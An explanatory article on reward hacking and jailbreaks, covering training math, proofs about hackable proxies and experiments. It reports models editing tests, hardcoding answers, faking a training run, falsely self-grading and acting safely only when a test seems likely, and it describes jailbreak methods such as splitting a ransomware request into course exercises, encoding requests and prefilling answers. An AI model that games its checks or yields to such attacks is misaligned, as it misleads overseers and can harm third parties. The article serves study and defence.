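# Reward hacking and jailbreaks: how the two failures differ and what defends against each

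## How a language model is trained and used, and where each failure enters

Reward hacking and jailbreaks are two ways an AI model ends up doing something its developers did not want. Reward hacking begins in training, when developers reward the model for scoring well on some measure and it learns to score well without doing the job the measure was meant to assess. A jailbreak happens after training, when someone using the finished model writes a prompt that gets it to give help it normally refuses.

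The example throughout is an invented coding assistant, a language model that can read and edit the code in a programmer's files and run commands.

### From raw text to a working assistant

The assistant is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, defines the network's weights as the strengths of those connections. Training changes these weights. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software builds a response by picking one token after another. The model is therefore a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this rule the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x.

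In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about programming, including a fair amount about malicious programs. Developers filter some harmful material out of the text beforehand, but a model that can find security holes in order to close them has learned much of what an intruder would want to know.

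A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them. A catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes the usual way to turn it into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate a fairly small set of well-written answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

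Refusal training uses the same tools. Some of the answers to imitate are refusals of harmful requests, and the scores favour declining such requests over complying. This training changes what the assistant does when somebody asks for malware, but it can leave most of what the assistant knows about malware intact. This fits NIST's description of attackers who later try to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities.

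The assistant then practises coding. Each task consists of a folder of code with a known bug and a set of automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. The assistant attempts each task several times. After each attempt a grader, which here is a script, runs the tests and returns a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. The training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and the rest less probable. This process, repeated over a great many tasks, is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Real developers mix and repeat these stages more than this sequence suggests, and refusal training may well continue alongside the coding practice.

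In the last stage, deployment, the developers connect the model to an interface, tools and often a filter that blocks harmful prompts or responses. They also write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so a user can change the prompt, x, but not the rule that turns prompts into responses.

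Each version of a model has fixed weights while it serves users, but developers keep retraining models after release, sometimes very quickly. In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, described a loop that trains its Composer model on data from live use. The loop takes about five hours to produce a new version, so Cursor can release several in a day. Cursor also warned of reward hacking within the loop. What users do with one version can affect how the next is trained, so if the company scores their reactions wrongly, the error enters training.

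### The assistant edits the tests

The developers want the coding practice to produce an assistant that repairs software properly, which is the intended objective. They can measure this only in part, because no script can check that a repair is right in every case that matters. They therefore train on a stand-in, the proxy reward, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Such stand-ins are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

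Suppose one practice task contains a function that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. 1 March 2024 is two days after 28 February, but the function returns one, so a test fails. In one attempt, the assistant adds the leap-year rule, the tests pass, and the score is 1. In another, it finds the bug but makes a mistake in the fix, so the test still fails and the score is 0. In a third, it changes the expected answer in the test file from two to one. The function is still wrong, but it now matches the altered test, so all the tests pass and the score is again 1.

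The grader scores the first and third attempts the same, so the algorithm makes both more probable. It makes the second less probable, although that attempt came much closer to what the developers wanted. The third attempt is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective. Reward hacking is also called specification gaming or proxy exploitation. Researchers have defined it formally in terms of two reward functions, where a change in behavior can raise the reward under one and lower it under the other. DeepMind (2020) compared it to a student who copies a classmate's homework, gets the right answers and learns nothing.

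Some coding agents do edit the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed explicit reward hacking in commercial coding agents using *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems designed to make cheating easy. An agent can cheat by changing the test files or by "hardcoding", which means writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without computing them.

The best-known case is much older and involves no language. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the aim well enough.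 Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The agent learned well, because circling earned more than finishing the race under the reward as written. DeepMind treats the targets as a "shaping" reward, points given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that these points changed which strategy was best. A better learning algorithm would have reached the lagoon sooner. Nobody attacked the system, which is one reason the case is a useful contrast to jailbreaks.

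### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

The boat agent was given only a score. It had no instruction to finish the race, so it could not disobey one. A language model gets its task in words, and this has given the term "reward hacking" a second meaning.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the first, misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the reward function but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. Whether this has happened depends on the model, the reward it trained against and the reward the developers would have used if they could have written it down, so a transcript of the model's behaviour is not enough to tell. The second meaning, "task gaming", is cheating on a task set in a prompt, which can be identified from the transcript alone. In one example from the essay, researchers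 at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a script for training a model run faster without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add a little random noise to its weights, so that it looked as if training had taken place.

The term is now often used in this second sense. In June 2026, Cursor published an audit of 731 attempts at coding problems by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, an Anthropic model whose training was complete. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history. Cursor called this reward hacking. Training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, but the audit examined the model's behavior during a test and could not show what caused it.

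The two often coincide. If the assistant edits tests during training, earns a reward of 1 and keeps editing tests for paying customers, both labels fit. Each can also occur without the other. Rogero recounts how OpenAI used a reward model meant to train a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models then brought up goblins. The reward was misspecified, but the models didn't cheat on any task. The essay on terminology cites experiments in which models began gaming tasks after training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking, with no faulty reward to reinforce it.

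The difference matters for repairs because closing a loophole in a grader removes one source of cheating, but cheating from another source will persist. From here on, "reward hacking" by itself refers to the training sense, and "task gaming" means cheating by a finished model on a task set in its prompt. A hack rate is the share of attempts at a task in which the model exploits the grader instead of doing the task. It can describe either reward hacking or task gaming, so it helps to check which one the researchers measured.

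### A user talks the assistant into it

After release, users can jailbreak the assistant. For example, a user asks it for a program that will encrypt the files on other people's computers and demand money to unlock them. The assistant refuses, as it was trained to. The user starts again, pretends to be teaching a security course, and asks for an exercise on searching folders, then one on encrypting whatever the search finds, then a sample payment notice. The assistant writes all three, and the user puts them together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

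*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a compact formal definition. Let M be the model and P a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to get a new prompt, T(P), and the model responds with M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

where Judge checks whether the response fulfils the malicious intent of a prompt. M is the same on both occasions. Only its input has changed.

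The second argument of Judge is the original request P rather than the rewritten one because, according to the survey, the rewriting may disguise the intent too thoroughly for a comparison to work. In the security-course story, for example, each answer looks like ordinary teaching material when compared with the user's final wording of the questions. The definition also excludes some things that people loosely call jailbreaks. An attempt does not count if the assistant would have answered the plain request anyway, because there was no refusal to get around. It also does not count if the assistant agrees but produces code that does nothing, because the attacker did not get what they requested in P.

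In practice, the prompt in the formula has to include the whole conversation, since the model draws on all of it when it answers. The model also samples its response from the policy, so M can give different outputs for the same input. A prompt that fails once can work on the next try, and retrying takes the attacker almost no effort.

### When the user is not the attacker

Indirect prompt injection is a different attack from a jailbreak, though it is often called one. Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to install a software library, and a stranger has added a line to the library's instruction file telling AI assistants to send the programmer's passwords to some address. If the assistant obeys, the injection has succeeded. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by who carries them out. The attacker in a jailbreak is the system's primary user, while the attacker in an indirect injection is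 a third party, and the primary user is often the victim. Indirect injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so the programmer's request and the stranger's line both reach it as text.

The vocabulary is unsettled here too. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and he faulted an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for classifying jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts them under "direct prompting attacks", but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that a third party can use in an injection. That makes some sense, because wording that gets a model to drop a refusal can also be hidden in a file. The defender's problem is still different, because the assistant should ignore the third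 party and keep serving its user during an injection, but refuse the user's request during a jailbreak.

The focus here is on jailbreaks, and injections are included only where the same evidence covers both. If a developer has published a model's weights, attackers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Those attacks also fall outside the definition, because they replace M instead of manipulating its input.

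## How training turns a flawed reward into a lasting habit

In the leap-year example, one attempt earned full marks by changing the expected answer in the test file. Nobody uses the code from a practice task, so that attempt is harmless by itself. The harm comes from the training algorithm, which uses the high score to make similar attempts more likely and repeats this at every step of a long run.

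### One step of reinforcement learning

Several of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes this algorithm for graders that return only 1 or 0. As before, the assistant attempts a task several times and the grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

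If a fraction p of the attempts passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the assistant makes 16 attempts at a task and one passes. The passing attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the 15 failures get about −0.26 each. If 12 of the 16 had passed, each pass would have got only about 0.58. A rare success therefore gets a large push. Developers want this when the success is a clever repair, but an attempt that passes by editing the test file gets the same push.

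When all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a bug is too hard for the assistant to fix, honest attempts therefore leave the weights unchanged. The first attempt that passes by editing the test gets the only positive advantage in its group, so training makes test editing more likely.

Two restraints limit how fast the policy changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move an attempt's probability beyond a set range around its old value. The other restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the policy it started as, π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. Neither restraint depends on whether the assistant did the job. Mroueh proves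 that, even with the KL penalty, the probability of passing settles above its starting level, where any response that scores 1 counts as passing.

The model uses the same weights for every task, so an adjustment that makes it more likely to edit the tests when fixing one bug can make it more likely to do so when fixing others.

### How a rare exploit spreads

An idealised example shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that every hack passes and every other attempt fails. Write h for the hack rate, so that the odds of hacking are h/(1 − h), and suppose that each training step multiplies those odds by the same factor g. After t steps,

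odds = gᵗ × starting odds.

In an experiment with a Qwen model, described later under training defences, the hack rate rose from roughly 0.09% to 79% in about 90 steps. The odds of hacking therefore rose from about 0.0009 to about 3.76 (0.79/0.21), a factor of some 4,200. An increase of about 10% in the odds per step, compounded over 90 steps, is enough to produce that rise, because the 90th root of 4,200 is about 1.10.

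| Training step | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 30 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 19% |
| 75 | 48% |
| 90 | 79% |

A developer who reads 20 random attempts at step 30 will probably see no hacks. If they read another 20 at step 60, they would see about four, even though nobody has changed the grader or told the model to cheat in between.

The constant factor has some basis in theory. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation describes a population in which each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. If the payoffs are fixed, the odds between any two types change by a constant factor per unit of time. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that a simple policy choosing from a fixed set of behaviours follows this equation when trained by natural gradient ascent. Ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it, because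 how strongly training reinforces a behaviour also depends on how common the behaviour already is, so a rare hack starts more slowly than in the table.

The example also favours hacking by assuming that honest attempts always fail. If they pass 90% of the time, a hack that always passes scores only 0.1 more on average, and the odds shift much more slowly. Hacking therefore raises the score most on tasks that the model can't yet do.

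Hacking grows unevenly in real training runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models practised coding problems with a loophole in the grader. They counted hacking as dominant from the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not reliably reach that step sooner. With the same starting model, the timing shifted when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. More attempts per problem sped up hacking, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made it worse.

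Chance also plays a large part in the onset of hacking. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of one training recipe to predict the typical onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. At the starting hack rate of 0.09%, a run with 256 attempts per step can expect about one hack every four steps, so the early climb depends on a few chance events.

Models also find some exploits more easily than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a language model judge with a planted bias. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to collect the bonus in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, but hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step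 478. In the other two combinations, hacking never became common.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the feature appeared more often in good or bad answers during the first 60 steps of the six runs, before any hacking began. In the run where hacking began last, the odds of finding the feature were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. In the run where it began first, the odds were about equal. The researchers propose that a feature found in good answers gets reinforced along with them, while a feature found mostly in bad answers has to overcome the penalty on those answers. Six runs are too few to be confident of this, but the explanation fits the algorithm, which scores whole responses and reinforces everything in them together.

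Once hacking had begun, the feature usually spread fast. The exception was a bonus for a rigid output format, which shows that a model can discover an exploit without being able to use it reliably. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use that format, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

All of these graders had a known weakness. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that writing a grader without any weakness is much harder than it sounds.

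Let J_proxy(π) be the proxy reward that policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) its average under a true reward that captures the intended objective. The proxy is hackable if the set of possible policies contains some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change in policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. For the coding assistant, π might fix 60% of bugs and leave the tests alone, while π′ edits the tests every time and fixes nothing. Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.

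Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's plan fixes which rooms it cleans. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the counted rooms and at worst skips the kitchen, so the owner loses nothing overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

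The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean just the kitchen, while another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. The kitchen robot has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, and the attic robot averages 0.5 on both. The attic robot scores higher on the proxy even though the owner is worse off with it.

The paper's main theorem generalises this. If every policy is possible, including those that choose actions with any mixture of probabilities, an unhackable proxy must be either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial proxy gives all policies the same expected reward, so a model can't learn anything from it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so a developer who could write one would have little need for a proxy. The theorem makes an exception when the true reward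 is itself trivial, because then no policy is better than another.

This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If each policy is a point on a map, the two rewards are like tilted planes above the map. Unless the planes tilt in the same direction, some change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

The proof requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all of its close neighbours. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the result, because those sets also contain open sets. With a finite list of policies, such as the robot's definite plans, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and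 actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Training a language model shifts probabilities by small amounts, which looks much more like the open-set case than the finite one.

However, a reward can be hackable without ever being hacked, because the definition requires only that a bad change of policy exists, and training may never come near it. The definition also counts changes that nobody would worry about. The paper that proposes it gives the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but a policy that did so while leaving the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable. The paper calls its definition "arguably too strict".

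Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with the original. Their definition starts from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to the developer's question of whether training hard on the proxy would make the model worse.

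### How much optimisation is too much?

The theorem gives no quantities. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied learned reward models instead of test scripts. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised language models against those smaller reward models. They could check the "true" quality as often as they liked by running the gold model.

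They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing any weights. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted were

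best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where the researchers estimated a and b separately for each method. Loosely, a is the early benefit of optimising and b is how quickly the proxy's errors eat it up.

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and returns to zero at d = 4. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2, a divergence of 4, corresponds to about 147 samples. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million. The largest experiment used 60,000 samples, or a d of about 3.2, so the return to zero in this example lies outside the tested range.

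Putting the same a and b into the reinforcement learning curve moves the peak to d ≈ 20. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, so the higher peak location does not mean that reinforcement learning is ten times safer.

They attribute the fall to optimisation taking the language model outside the range of responses on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will eventually write answers that score well but are too long. Bigger reward models had a smaller b, and more comparisons also improved the gold score. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early. It did not measurably improve quality at a given divergence, although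 they thought this might depend on their settings.

These older results have limits. The gold model is only a stand-in for people. The paper also advises caution in extrapolating to models that could actively manipulate a grader, since the models it tested were too weak to do so. Later work has supported the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the analysis. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes log M, up to a constant factor, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing. This ceiling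 is hard to raise because doubling log M means squaring M, for instance from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

### When hacks appear in language models

A reward model's errors vary in degree, and output quality declines gradually as a language model is optimized against it. A test script more often has a specific loophole, which the model may or may not find. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily language models find such loopholes.

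*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a small test case from an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the code that checks the answer, so it can rewrite the check. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which the researchers did not use in training, is 1 if the arithmetic is right for the original numbers and target.

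With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The rest got better at arithmetic. One of the models that hacked was asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed several times and then changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

The researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the check, and o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these. The models still almost never hacked after this stage, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, reached hacking rates of 80–90%. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero, which is good evidence that these few examples caused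 it. Even with the cheating solutions included, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero and two smaller models stayed under 20%.

The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct such problems before and after this training. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model mostly cheated in a different way, writing the expected answers into its code instead of replacing the check, so it had apparently learned something broader than a single trick.

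Models learned to hack more easily in four "vulnerability games" from a team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research. The team presented *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, and IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the games. In the first, models received harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test. In the second, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and learned to always say yes when audits were rare. In the third, models were rewarded for writing summaries that shared words with a reference text, and they increased the overlap at the expense of quality. In the fourth, models had to write code in a data file that also contained a score field, and they learned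 to change the score.

In the self-grading and writing-style games, models came across the exploit by chance, and training amplified it. The summary game required no chance discovery, because copying a few more words earned a little more reward from the start. Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved while the exploits spread, so a developer watching only those scores could miss the problem. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than the same exploits learned by imitation. IBM's article calls the exploits general skills that carry over to new tasks, but the paper's abstract says more cautiously that they transfer in "structured but limited ways".

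By contrast, *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce hacking through training. The researchers used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with hints in the problem descriptions. They varied the training set-up in many ways, mostly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Even the slow rise in one run was overstated, because some of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that had passed weak tests.

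Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason. EleutherAI fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The researchers suspect that learning some hacks doesn't readily give Qwen 3 models a general tendency to hack.

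That can't be the full explanation, since Qwen 3 models learned to hack in *SimHack* and, after seeding, in *Countdown-Code*. How the loopholes are spread across tasks may also matter. In *Countdown-Code*, every task had the same loophole, in a file the model had to return anyway, so each success made the next more likely. EleutherAI's graders each had a different loophole, so a trick that worked on one problem earned no reward on most of the others. Training could build a habit only if the model learned more generally that looking for loopholes earns reward. This is a guess, and one result counts against it. EleutherAI also tried different mixes of exploit types in training, and the Qwen models still learned to hack slowly, if at all.

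A follow-up by EleutherAI shows that a model's hacks can look less accidental as they become more frequent. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, without reinforcement learning, and tested saved copies of the model on types of exploit that were not in those examples. The hack rate rose from 0.03% to 61%. In an early copy, the written reasoning for 62.5% of the successful exploits did not mention cheating, bypassing or anything similar, and these exploits looked like accidents. In a later copy, their share was only about 17%.

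Newer models may not need to discover exploits by accident. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay from 2025, argues that older systems found exploits through random exploration, while recent ones often reason about how a task is scored and then cheat on purpose. It cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to hack the reward in 1–2% of its attempts at METR's test tasks. If a model starts a new round of training with such a tendency, hacking can become common sooner. In the constant-odds example, starting from 1% instead of 0.09% means that half of all attempts are hacks by about step 50 instead of about step 76.

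## Why a prompt can undo refusal training

After refusal training, the assistant almost always declines a plain request for malware that encrypts other people's files. But each rewording of that request is a new input with its own probability of refusal, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The assistant can therefore refuse one prompt and comply with another that asks for the same program. Much of the research on jailbreaks tries to explain why refusal carries over so poorly between prompts.

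### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the source of the standard explanation, proposes two causes. One is competing objectives. Training teaches the model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives don't conflict on most prompts, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. A user who pretends to teach a security course, for example, presents a harmful request as a kind of task for which the model has often earned high scores. Other prompts add a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow while refusing in its usual way.

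Wei and colleagues doubt that bigger models will remove this conflict, because it comes from the training objective. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model and a term that rewards predicting ordinary text well. Both terms limit how much refusal training can change the model. The model therefore learns a compromise between refusing and its other training goals, and it complies with some prompts it should refuse.

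The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than refusal training does. A model may learn from the web to read a standard encoding that turns sentences into strings of letters and digits. If its refusal training included nothing like that encoding, the model can understand a harmful request written in it and answer instead of refusing.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues collected 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or gathered when attacking their own models. They put each request to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in about 30 ways and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 helped with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. The best single method got help with 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 84% from Claude, and at least one method worked on each model for every request. On a further 317 requests, which the researchers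 had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest methods worked for 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Comparing nearly identical prompts gives better evidence about causes. GPT-4 helped with 25% of the harmful requests when accompanying instructions ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal, and with none when the researchers reversed those instructions. Claude's figures were 16% and zero. The competing objectives explanation would predict this difference, since the requests were the same and only the instructions changed.

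Mismatched generalisation made GPT-4 more vulnerable to encoded requests than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4's abilities had grown beyond what its refusal training covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the requests, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them and helped with 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that any safeguard, including a classifier, needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards.

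Training a model to refuse one kind of attack can leave it open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed, and Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role play, but several other kinds of attack still worked.

All this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no access to the commercial models' weights or training data. A prompt based on a hypothesis can succeed for some other reason. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) still uses Wei and colleagues' two causes to organise the literature, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for one of them, mismatched generalisation, in tests that combined several techniques. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more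 cautious, calling the two causes a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures poorly understood.

A jailbroken model may still internally mark a request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that the pattern marking a request as harmful is partly separate from the pattern that leads to refusal. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm pattern is present.

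Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found something similar partway through harmful answers. They inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and read the network's activity at that point. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, even though the model would have continued the harmful answer without intervention. The two kinds of conversation were much harder to separate immediately after the prompt. So a model can start a harmful answer while the signal is still weak and continue even after it becomes clear.

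Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its quality, but an awkwardly disguised request can also make the model worse at the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier research that found performance losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. The study itself found that the loss shrinks considerably as models become more capable, so it is less likely to spoil the answer an attacker gets.

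### Why the opening words matter so much

A second line of research examines where refusal training takes effect within a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models on 330 harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. About 96% of the Llama chat model's answers and 97% of the Gemma chat model's began with the same one or two stock refusal phrases.

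The researchers then forced the base models, which had no refusal training, to begin their answers with such a phrase. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model that has just written the start of an apology will usually finish it, because that is how such text continues in its pretraining data. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

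Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They also supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue. Llama 2 almost never produced harmful content without a supplied opening, but it did so 42% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57% of the time with forty.

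The probability of a harmful answer h shows why this is fragile. If h₁ is its first token, then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, π(h₁ | x). If that factor falls to 0.001 and the second stays at 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe in a test. But if anything gets the model past h₁, the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9.

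An attacker who supplies the opening of the response writes part of the response as well as the prompt, so this is not a jailbreak in the sense used here. Anyone who runs a published model on their own machine can do it, and some developers have offered it as a feature. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this leading open-weight model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they had fixed the opening of its answer. An ordinary user can only use the prompt to make a compliant opening more likely. The finding is therefore relevant to competing objectives, since an instruction may only need to influence the first few words, after which the model tends to continue consistently with them.

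#### Why training stops at the surface

Qi and colleagues explain why each stage of training lets the model rely on how it opens a refusal. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change their minds, so the model has no example of that to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores only what the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has no later harmful text to penalise. Qi and colleagues liken this shortcut to reward hacking because the model earns its safety score by learning a few opening phrases.

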